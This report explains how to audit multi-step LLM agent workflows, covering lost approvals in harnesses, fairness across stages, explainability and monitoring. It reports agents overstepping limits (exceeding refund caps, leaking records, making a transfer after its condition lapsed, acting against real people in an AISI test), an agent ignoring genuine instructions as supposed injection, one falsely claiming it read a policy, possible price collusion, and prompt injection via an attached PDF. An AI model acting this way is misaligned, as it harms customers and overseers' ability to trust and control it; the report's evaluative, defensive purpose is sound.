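A human approval has to pass from the person's screen through the harness to the payment system. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the approval reaches the payment system.

Deng and colleagues set two requirements for an approval. No rejected action may happen, and every approved action must happen within a set number of turns, as long as it is still possible and its conditions still hold. An agent that never does anything would pass a test of the first requirement alone. They therefore ran each case twice from the same business records, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject", and checked the records afterwards instead of trusting the agent's account. They applied this design at three places where a decision could get lost.

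| Where the decision could get lost | Test | Approved actions completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 100 paired retail cases on each of three models | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| The harness, after a pause | Approvals and rejections restored in the CrewAI framework | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| The harness, with parallel approvals | Two approved cancellations confirmed together in Google's ADK framework | One of the two in every task | None reported |
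| The workflow's routing | 59 comparable public workflows | All 59, by selection | 4 of 59 |

At the model layer, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100, and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97. In one of the seven unfinished cases, the model cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. In another, the model told the customer about a price difference and asked for confirmation, which a careful shop might well want. A further 3,300 approvals led to 68 incomplete cases, or about 2%.

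At the harness layer, the researchers held the model's tool calls fixed, so any loss had to come from the software. CrewAI's harness can pause a run to wait for a person's approval and resume it later. When the pause fell in a workflow with parallel branches or a routing step, CrewAI recorded the approval but never put the approved step back on its list of work. After the researchers corrected this, all 672 approved actions went through.

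The ADK fault appeared when a person approved two cancellations and both replies reached the harness in one message. The harness then carried out only one cancellation, on all three tasks and with all three models. When the replies arrived separately, the records showed both orders cancelled. Replays in two other frameworks, OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph, lost no approved actions in the valid comparisons.

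For the routing tests, Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows from n8n, a platform for building automations by linking steps, without using a model. Three of the four faulty workflows did not check whether the answer was "Approve" or "Reject", and went on to send a customer reply, queue a video and publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the record. All four would have passed a check that an approval step exists.

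The faults exist, but these results are weak evidence of how common they are. Deng and colleagues picked retail cases they expected to cause trouble. The 672 CrewAI approvals reuse 42 proposals involving 20 customers, so they amount to one fault repeated many times, and the ADK result rests on three tasks. For the n8n sample, the researchers started with 100 workflows, chosen from 5,606 for their readable approval paths. Even in a random sample, 4 failures in 59 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 16%. The harness results also apply only to the software versions tested.

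In the refund agent example, a customer whose approved refund never arrives will probably complain. But if the shop pays a refund that its staff rejected, the customer has no reason to complain, and the fault could last until someone compares the payments with the decisions.

### Allowed steps in a forbidden sequence

Suppose the shop lets the agent change a customer's bank details, ask the customer to confirm them, and pay a refund. The agent must not pay into a new account until the customer has confirmed it. It follows this rule if it changes the details, gets them confirmed and then pays. It breaks the rule if it takes the same three kinds of step in a different order, getting the old details confirmed, then changing them and paying.

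An ordinary permission can't express this, because it records only which agent may use which tool. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, cite a formal definition with the missing information. It treats such a rule as a function of four things:

decision = f(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

Koch and Wellbrock, who reviewed 24 sources on agents, conclude that neither prompts nor fixed permissions are enough to enforce rules that depend on an agent's sequence of actions. A model-level evaluation can also miss violations of these rules. If it grades the bank change and the payment as separate requests, both are correct.

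One good run isn't enough to show that a workflow is reliable, either. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents chose similar kinds of actions each time but were much less consistent about the order.

Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%. Agents can also break shared rules without being attacked. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company where five service roles, such as support and billing, could each compensate the same customer. Each role had its own limit, and a shared cap applied to the total. Total payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but under pressure to perform they did so less often and paid out more.

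An approved step can become forbidden before the system carries it out. In a banking test by Deng and colleagues, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used up the money, so the condition no longer held. In all four such cases, with each of the three models, the agent system made the transfer anyway.

### Several agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers). Within each comparison, every agent ran on the same model. The job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the software should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both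 requirements was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between the two.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

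The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. In the sepsis teams, agents were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it once they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The same behaviours explained the recommender results less well, with a consistent effect only for Opus 4.7.

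Mutual review and a group chat didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The experiment covers only Claude models and uses the single agent's choice as its baseline. The two goals conflict, so software that missed more patients also saved money.

Agents that work for the same employer at least share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person and compete for a limited resource. It uses 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code before a deadline. For each scenario, it compares a team of separate agents with a single coordinator acting for everyone.

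The teams that could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, the team sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. That team achieved 7% when its members could not communicate. The code-merging team reached 81%, compared with 92% for the coordinator. In the clinic, when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's team booked urgent patients and rebooked the patients they displaced in 57% of cases, compared with 93% for its coordinator.

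Letting agents message each other did not always help. Clinic teams on Opus 5 did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because they could still read one another's notes on the patients. In the group bookings, someone's special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but the message entered that agent's context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Opus 5's failed runs were repeated with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they were repeated without the check.

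A coordinator has the advantage of receiving everyone's information in one place, which may not be possible in real life. Some of the gap between the coordinator and the team therefore comes from keeping people's information separate. The gap can also change. With firmer booking instructions, the Opus 5 clinic team rose from 71% to 95% and overtook its coordinator, although the coordinator didn't get the same instructions.

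Agents on the same model can also fail by acting alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents chose between services with limited room. The researchers gave each agent a random number, either the same one for the whole group or a different one for each member. With two models, the groups completed more work when the numbers differed. The agents in those groups picked each service at nearly the same overall rate in both versions, so testing one agent at a time would have found almost no difference.

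*EAIR* adds failures that arise when agents in different roles pass work along. Ma and colleagues ran five simulated workplaces 1,158 times with ten models per workplace. Besides the compensation cap, they found the following:

- An agent with access to confidential records answered a colleague's question, and restricted information reached someone with no right to it in 70 of 90 runs. The agent could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did.
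- The workflow sent a contract away from the only reviewer who had the relevant policy in 149 of 240 runs.
- After several handoffs, the final email to a customer misstated whether the company had approved a discount, or submitted it for approval, in 38 of 150 runs.
- Reviewers wrongly blamed a supplier for an incident in 20% of runs when a vice-president with power over them made the accusation, and in 1.7% when an intern did.

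Later steps caught some errors and let others through. In the discount workflow, they stopped 60 of 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer. In the confidential records workflow, the agent relaying the answer passed on 70 of 73 improper disclosures. So extra steps help only if one of them checks for the particular error. The researchers designed the workplaces to bring out these failures, so the rates don't predict those at a real company. Most of the workplaces also lack a single-agent comparison, so *EAIR* is better evidence of where teams of agents fail than of how much worse they are than a single agent.

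### Would better models be enough?

Better models can make workflows more reliable by reducing the errors that accumulate across steps. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, 98% of 20-step runs would succeed. On Li and colleagues' workflows, the average score rose from 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.5% for Opus 5. But newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 58%, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 65%. People also give better agents longer jobs, and at 99.9% per step, a 200-step run would succeed only 82% of the time.

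Consistency has improved more slowly than average success. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely on general assistant tasks, though recent models broke far fewer rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs vary more.

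The gap between what a model says and the tool calls it makes lies within the model, so training should be able to close it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small trial that trained models on 80 harmful requests with text refusals and 80 harmless ones with normal answers. In three cases, the models also made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled the tested harmless requests. Others stopped using tools for harmless requests as well, or produced garbled calls. In Deng and colleagues' 300 retail cases, no rejected action was carried out. This is encouraging about newer models, but a person had explicitly said no in those cases, and recognising a harmful request unaided is harder.

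A better model can do little about lost approvals. In ADK, the same cancellation was lost with all three models, and the n8n faults could occur without a model. A more capable agent might check the order records, notice that a cancellation is missing and try again, but only if the harness gives it another turn. It might also help a programmer find the fault before release.

For rules about sequences of actions, the choice of model matters when the agent can look up what has already happened. In the compensation test, GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded the cap on total refunds in two of six runs, while Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 exceeded it in all six. A payment system that adds up earlier refunds and refuses any refund that takes the total over the cap would enforce the rule with any of these models. The choice of model matters less when the information changes after the model has made its request.

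For teams, the evidence suggests that capability alone will not solve the problem. In the work of Srinivasan and colleagues, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on another. In the shared computing budget, Opus 5's team reached 30% of the best possible value, compared with 12% for the weaker Sonnet 5's team, but it fell further behind its own coordinator. In *EAIR*, no model was the safest in all five workplaces.

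Changing the workflow had a clearer effect. Ma and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the controls, for example by sending the requester's permissions with each question about confidential records. The original failures then recurred in 3 of 100 new runs. Those runs used only one model, and an AI auditor still flagged 30 other problems in them.

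## What do fairness, explainability, robustness, ethics and governance mean when a system acts in steps?

A workflow can fail even when its model passes, so an auditor has to apply each dimension to whole runs and their effects. Governance and robustness carry over with some adaptation. Fairness carries over for final outcomes, such as who gets a refund, but auditors have no accepted way to score unequal treatment in the steps before the outcome. Explainability and ethics are the hardest to adapt. Auditors have no accepted way to measure whether an explanation of a whole run is true, or whether a company was right to leave a particular judgement to an agent.

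| Dimension | What the auditor examines | Evidence that would count | What a model-level test still contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Each group's treatment from the first step to the last | Selection rates for every stage and overall; matched cases sent through the whole workflow | Bias in a single step |
| Explainability | Why the run ended as it did | The record of the run, and reruns with one thing changed | The reasons for one output, given its input |
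| Robustness | Results when tools, memory, conditions or outside content go wrong | Paired runs with and without the disturbance | The model's handling of altered text |
| Ethics | Which judgements people handed to the agent, and whom its actions affect | A reasoned record of delegation, consent and effects on outsiders | The model's ability to recognise unacceptable conduct |
| Governance | The agents in operation, their owners and their authority | An inventory that matches the access rights in use | A review of the model's developer |

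### How small disparities multiply

The four-fifths rule is a screening test from US employment guidelines. It divides a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group, and a result below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination.

Suppose a hiring agent receives 8,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. It searches them for relevant résumés, scores the ones it finds, and invites the best candidates to an interview. At each stage it keeps 50% of the remaining candidates from group A and 45% from group B.

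| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio for this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4,000 of 8,000 | 3,600 of 8,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scoring | 2,000 of 4,000 | 1,620 of 3,600 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Invitation | 1,000 of 2,000 | 729 of 1,620 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

A three-stage workflow can fail the four-fifths rule even if every stage passes it. If the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is 0.9 at each stage, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which is below the 0.80 threshold. This multiplication is exact even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each rate counts only the candidates who reached that stage. For an overall ratio of 0.80, three equal stages would each need a ratio of about 0.93, and ten would each need about 0.98.

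Stages can also offset each other. A search with a ratio of 0.75 followed by scoring with a ratio of 1.10 gives 0.825 overall, which passes. But the higher ratio in scoring doesn't help the people from group B whom the search left out. An auditor therefore needs the ratio for each stage as well as the overall one.

### Evidence of bias in agents

Most studies of bias still test a single decision. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models fictional profiles from hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the name on each to suggest one of six combinations of race and gender. Of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, four showed a consistent difference between the groups, all in hiring. Profiles with white men's names scored lowest in all four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the top group. The four-fifths ratio fell below 0.80 only once,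 to 0.77, when Anthropic's Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names.

These effects are small, and the benchmark does not test a real workflow, because each decision was a single model call that used no tools. The effects also run in the opposite direction to the bias in the résumé search that Wilson and Caliskan audited, which mostly favoured White-associated names. A hiring agent could combine a search that favours one group with scoring that slightly favours another, so we cannot predict from either test who would get an interview.

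An earlier draft of the benchmark reported a much larger disparity because of a statistical error that other auditors could easily repeat. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs on identical input. Even when all the differences are noise, the highest and lowest of six numbers are further apart on average than two numbers are. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gaps are 2.53σ and 1.13σ, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the model treated all six groups identically. The draft had found a ratio of about 2.4. Morla and colleagues now compare the six-group gap with the gap that noise alone would produce among six groups.

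The evidence from customer service is more worrying. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), real people used a retail agent built on GPT-4o to change orders and return goods. The agent completed 50.6% of the tasks for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The ratio of 0.78 would fail the four-fifths rule, although that rule does not apply to retail. The gap was about 8 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over, but the older group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Age, education and experience with AI did not explain the difference.

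GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ for current agents. But testers could still miss such a gap, because they often have a second model play the customer, which gives one success rate for everybody. In this study, the simulated rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so the simulation was less accurate for the group that the agent served worse.

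Models working in a group can be more or less biased than the same models working alone. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three models debate whether a person was a credit risk or earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured bias in several ways, including the gap in accuracy between predictions for men and for women. In one group, the models had gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 when working alone and 0.133 or 0.136 after debating, depending on how they exchanged drafts. In another group, gaps of 0.095 to 0.109 fell to as little as 0.077.

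On this measure, debate reduced the gap by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% and 45%, respectively. Some of this is probably noise, since the income test covered only 488 people and five changed predictions in the smaller group could shift the gap by more than two points. Large percentage increases can also come from a starting gap close to zero. Even so, the results give an auditor no basis for predicting a team's bias from tests of its members.

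A workflow can also disadvantage people who share no protected characteristic, which an audit that compares outcomes only by race and gender would miss. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated a résumé screen in which each candidate had two summaries with the same content, one written by a person and one by the model doing the screening. Candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this kind of unfairness far less than demographic bias.

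### Unequal treatment before the outcome

Two customers can both get their refund, even though one waits a week longer and answers twice as many questions. These differences can come from the information the agent retrieves, the tools it chooses, the effort it makes and its decisions to involve a person.

Retrieval is the easiest of these to test separately. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes a method for testing the résumé-ranking stage. AI agents write synthetic résumés in two phases that keep qualifications separate from demographic signals. A ranking system like those in commercial use then ranks the résumés. The method calculates several fairness measures and corrects for false alarms from running many tests at once. An auditor can use it to calculate the first ratio in the hiring table, but not the later ones.

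Evidence on fairness in tool choice so far mostly concerns suppliers. *BiasBusters* (2025) offered agents several tools that did the same job and found that they favoured some providers over others. The best predictor of the choice was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request. Small edits to a description could shift the choice, so a supplier could win business from agents by rewording its own. Such bias would also affect customers if, for example, the refund agent chose a different returns courier for requests in another dialect, but *BiasBusters* doesn't test that.

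The effort a system puts into each case is harder to score. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and a LLaMA model for career advice on behalf of eight identity groups. Neither model refused anyone, so an audit of refusals alone would have rated both as fair. The researchers therefore also compared the language of the answers. Morla and colleagues let models request one more piece of information before deciding, and found no reliable difference between groups in how often the models asked. In a running workflow, an auditor could compare the number of lookups, retries and questions for matched claims. But more questions may reflect either suspicion or care, and there is no agreement on which numbers count as unfair.

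Involving a person raises the same problem. IMDA describes a recruitment platform, X0PA, where people decide who is shortlisted and who is finally selected. X0PA warns its users that agents may give lower-confidence evaluations of candidates with little historical data. If low-confidence cases go to a recruiter, newcomers to the labour market will wait longer, though they may also get a fairer hearing. To judge whether escalation helped or harmed these candidates, an auditor needs to compare the outcomes of escalated cases with those of the rest, as well as check the escalation rate.

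### The record, the written reasoning and the cause

Suppose the refund agent turns down a claim for a faulty kettle, and the customer asks why. The answer could refer to any of these:

- **The record** shows what happened. The agent fetched the order, read the returns policy, requested no payment and sent a refusal.
- **The written reasoning** is text that the model produced along the way, perhaps that the return period had expired.
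- **The cause** is whatever made the difference to the outcome. It might be the date, or it might be an old note in the agent's memory that this customer complains a lot.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The evidence for treating this text as the cause of the answer is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with hints that pointed toward an answer, and counted the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the hint's influence. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule more often than average.

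So a stated reason such as "the return period had expired" is more trustworthy from some models than from others. These percentages come from questions with planted hints, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, did the grading, so they aren't error rates for refund decisions. Explanations may be less faithful in long runs, as *Lie to Me* also cites research in which faithfulness declined as the reasoning grew longer. IMDA similarly warns people who supervise agents that a chain of thought may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

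A model's written reasoning can still help an overseer notice trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some cases and may not last. By December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evidence from testing frontier models that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). An audit method that relies on reading a model's reasoning may therefore work less well after the next model update, even if the rest of the workflow stays the same.

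Finding the cause takes an experiment. Morla and colleagues give a definition that suits workflows, in which the tester holds everything else constant, changes the signal that enters one component, runs the workflow again and compares the actions:

Δ_c = E[δ(a_g, a_g₀)]

Here c is the component, a_g is the action with the signal for group g, a_g₀ is the action with the signal for a reference group, and δ records whether the decision flipped or how far the score moved. E is the average over many cases. The definition is about demographic signals, but a tester can also use it for other suspected causes. *AgentFairBench* applies it only to the model's final decision, so applying it to each component of a running workflow is still only a proposal.

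In the kettle case, the tester could rerun the claim ten times with the note in memory and ten times without it. If the agent refuses eight times with the note and twice without it, the note makes refusal much more likely. The note may still not have caused the refusal in the original run, since the agent sometimes refuses without it. The tester also needs a safe copy of the order database and payment system as they were on the day of the original run.

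Experiments can also show how a model generally behaves. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built profiles from a freelance marketplace and varied their attributes in every combination to estimate how much weight a model gave each one. The model gave weight to skills and experience, as it should, but it also inferred more from some features than their relevance to the job justified. Such experiments are better evidence of what drives a model's choices than the reasons it gives when asked, but they describe its average behaviour and don't explain why a particular freelancer lost a project.

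Tools such as SHAP can still explain a single step, but if the agent refused because it never fetched the kettle's warranty, SHAP can't attribute the refusal to the missing document. An auditor can check whether the record of a run is complete and test suspected causes one at a time. No accepted score measures whether the resulting explanation of a long run is faithful.

### Robustness beyond altered text

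Testers can add typing errors to a message to see how the model handles bad input. The refund agent must also handle a payment tool that times out, an outdated memory, a policy that changed overnight, and an email with hidden instructions. Testers can check each of these with the same basic method they use for a model, by running a task with and without the disturbance and comparing the results.

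The comparison must include side effects. Suppose the agent handles 90 of 100 claims correctly on a normal day and 88 when the payment tool sometimes times out. The drop is only two points, but it matters greatly whether the agent left the affected customers waiting or paid them twice. A tester can count double payments directly and should report them separately from the success rate.

Memory adds a disturbance that builds up over time. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for unsafe changes in agents' memories, gives examples from customer service. An agent may remember giving full refunds for lost parcels and then offer them to customers who signed for their delivery. It may remember that cheap gifts have no warranty and reject every repair request for a gift, although regulations require the same warranty. Or it may read on a forum that customers who return more than 15% of their purchases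 are cheats, and make it a rule to decline their claims automatically. Each memory may have been harmless or even correct when the agent stored it. Testers won't find these failures if they start every run with an empty memory.

Outdated documents cause similar errors. IMDA describes an agent that Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built to fill in security questionnaires. The agent made mistakes when its files held several versions of a document, some of them expired, or when it copied an earlier answer that relied on an expired document. The company added version and expiry data, and used fixed rules to pass only current documents to the agent. An auditor can easily test such a fix by adding an expired policy to the files and checking whether the agent ever receives it.

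A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, so it may follow instructions hidden in that material. For example, a customer might attach a PDF saying that staff have already approved the refund, and the model might act on it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every path that untrusted data can take through the system, so that testers know where to plant attacks. Testers should report the share of attacks that led to a forbidden action and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completed.

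An agent can also fail by mistaking genuine instructions for an attack. In one run from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer wanted a refund for an $899-a-month subscription. The company's instructions required the agent to go through a script of alternatives first, even if the customer had already declined them. The agent decided that these instructions looked like prompt injection and ignored them, though it kept to its $500 refund limit and prepared to pass the case to someone with more authority. This agent might still score well on a test of resistance to hidden instructions.

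Auditors can reuse more of their model-level method for robustness than for the other four dimensions. But they have not agreed on which disturbances to test or how serious a double payment is compared with a delayed one, so robustness scores for agents are rarely comparable.

### Judgement, consent and people outside the workflow

The company had not asked the agent to judge whether the sales script was fair. Many people would sympathise with its decision to skip the script, but an agent with that freedom might also skip a fraud check that it judged rude. A score for "machine ethics" doesn't show whether a decision was the agent's to make, since an agent with a sound moral opinion may still be deciding something that belongs to someone else. An ethics audit of a workflow therefore has to establish which judgements the company handed over to the agent and whether it had good reasons for doing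 so.

An agent can also exercise too little judgement. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) includes a simulated passenger who reports discriminatory conduct by a driver and asks for a refund and protection for future passengers with access needs. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agrees that the conduct was unacceptable but refuses the refund because the ride took place. It offers a $50 credit and promises to report on a review within five business days. The researchers fault it for formulaic language and for taking no concrete protective action. It is debatable whether an agent should be able to suspend a driver on one person's word, but someone should be able to, and an auditor can ask how quickly a case like this reaches that person.

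Consent also becomes more complicated when the system acts. IMDA says organisations should tell users what an agent can do, which data it can reach and what users are responsible for. Telling people is only part of getting their consent, and the information can go out of date. A customer who agreed in March that the agent could read her order did not agree to let it keep a permanent note about her complaints, or use a tool added in June that edits her bank details. An assessor could check what her consent covered by comparing the dated notice she saw with the tools and memory the agent had when it acted.

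Some of the people an agent affects never use it. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included a pause in its riskiest tests, tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. Agents that work as designed can also harm outsiders. IMDA warns that pricing agents at different companies might observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Shoppers would pay more, and a survey of the agents' users wouldn't reach them. Before release, an ethics audit should list such groups and name someone who can receive their complaints.

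Responsibility is then spread over many parties. IMDA's simplified value chain includes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the companies that build agents, the organisations that deploy them and the end users. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to set out the other parties' duties in contracts. That is a sensible default for the shop's customers, who can't be expected to know who made the model, but it is harder on the shop, which may be unable to inspect a supplier's agent. IMDA suggests that such a deployer ask for more disclosure, look for another product or give the agent a narrower job.

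Sharing responsibility equally seems to work badly in teams of agents. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, one version told every programming agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and another told the programming agents to report concerns to the manager, who would decide. Both were less reliable than naming one safety lead. Companies are not teams of agents, so the finding may not apply to them, but it agrees with older research on human bystanders that the paper cites.

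Some parts of ethics-based auditing, such as describing the system's purpose and assessing its effects on people, still apply when a system acts in steps. The result is still an argument that readers can accept or dispute. No test yet gives an accepted score for how well judgement was delegated, whether consent was valid or how much outsiders were harmed.

### An inventory, an owner and limits

A governance audit of a model mainly examines the company that developed it. For an agentic workflow, the auditor has to examine the organisation that runs the agents, starting with whether it knows how many agents it has. Stability Solutions, one of IMDA's case studies, runs 26 internal agents across almost all of its functions. An organisation may also acquire agents without noticing, as part of software it buys. To address this, the drug company MSD restricts agents in suppliers' products to those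 products unless it approves a wider scope.

IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity, and issuing and tracking all identities in one central system. Each agent's entry should also show its permissions and who is accountable for it, and the organisation should record whether the agent acts independently or for a particular person. An auditor can then compare the entries with the agents in use. If the payment system accepts requests from 40 agent identities but the central system lists only 36, the organisation cannot show that the other four are supervised. The auditor can also count agents without an owner, owners who have left the company, and permissions that no agent has used for months.

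IMDA allows an agent's identity to be tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is weak, because an agent can't answer to a regulator or compensate a customer. A department is little better if nobody in it has the authority to switch the agent off. PwC Singapore assigns responsibility more clearly for an agent system that drafts reports. A use case owner answers for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and specialists approve each draft.

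Software can enforce ownership by limiting an agent's authority. IMDA advises that permissions cover only what the task needs, expire after a set time or session, and not pass from one agent to another. A person should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. In the refund workflow, an employee who can approve up to 500 euros should not be able to set up an agent that pays 1,000.

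Dayos, an automation company, limits what its agent can do by type of task. It scored every kind of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It never handles the remaining 10%, such as security changes. These percentages describe the company's workload and don't measure safety, but the limits give an auditor a clear rule to check the agent's actions against.

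Existing identity systems were built for people and for software with fixed permissions. As IMDA acknowledges, they work poorly when one agent serves several people with different rights, or when an agent creates other agents to help it. A helper agent may exist for only two minutes, so a catalogue that staff update monthly would miss it. If the central system issues every identity and other software rejects requests without one, even a short-lived agent must be in the catalogue before it can do anything.

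## How is a whole workflow tested before and after release?

A workflow test gives the refund agent a customer's request, lets the whole system run and checks what changed in the shop's records. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, advises organisations to run such tests before release, roll agents out gradually and keep testing them in use. The framework covers what to test, but not how many runs are enough or how often graders are wrong, both of which affect how far a good result can be trusted.

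### A test plan for the refund agent

IMDA's list covers task completion, compliance with policy, tool calls and the response to errors. It also recommends testing agents both individually and together. If the shop divides the refund workflow among three agents in sequence, its plan might include these tests:

| What to test | Test case | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | A customer asks for 140 euros back for a broken lamp | The payment system shows one payment of 140 euros to that customer |
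| Policy | Claims for 199, 200 and 201 euros, and a 240-euro claim split in two | The harness holds exactly the refunds that the approval rule covers |
| Tools | A customer changes her bank details and asks for a refund | The agent uses only permitted tools, enters the right values and pays only after she confirms the new account |
| Faults | The payment tool makes a payment but times out before replying | The customer receives one payment, and the email matches it |
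| One agent alone | The policy agent receives a summary with the wrong purchase date | It checks the order or asks staff |
| All agents together | The first agent passes on the wrong date in a full run | A later agent or a control stops the wrong payment |

The plan needs both claims the agent should pay and claims it should refuse, just as Deng and colleagues paired every approval with a rejection.

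A run can look safe because the agent never got far enough to do harm. Nag and colleagues label such runs "safe by incompetence" and separate them from runs in which the agent recognised a malicious request and refused it. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea dealt with the same problem in a joint test of three unnamed models on office and customer service tasks, including refunds. They marked a safety condition as "not applicable" if the agent never took the step it concerned (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). In Korea's runs with the smallest model, 82% of the conditions were not applicable.

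One agent in the joint test failed to open the policy on sharing customer data. It reported that it had read the file, then made up a policy and followed it. The shop can test for this by making its returns policy unavailable and checking whether the refund agent stops or asks for help.

Permissions need a test that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The tester can use the agent's identity to send a forbidden request straight to the payment system and see whether the system rejects it. If the tester only asks the agent to make the request and the agent declines, the payment system's control hasn't been tested.

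Controls can fail too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested agents in 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Without added controls, agents made a forbidden change to the database in 11.1% of conversations. Im then added controls that checked the evidence before a change, asked the agent to correct a rejected change, or handed the case to a person, but none significantly reduced that rate. In the conversations that Im traced, the controls rejected valid requests because the summary they received left out the order's status and the customer's authentication.

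### Data boundaries at City Developments Limited

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has an internal chatbot that answers managers' questions about the business. A supervisor agent checks the user's role and passes the question to a specialist agent for one of four domains, such as property or finance. CDL identified data leakage as a key risk, and the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether users could get data they had no right to see.

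Knovel tested seven user accounts against all four domains, a total of 28 combinations. The chatbot should answer questions in an account's permitted domains and refuse them in the others, so the tests can reveal both leaks and wrongful refusals. The testers logged in to restricted accounts, asked ordinary questions and gradually moved towards forbidden data. For example, someone with access to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, to help distinguish real leaks from invented figures.

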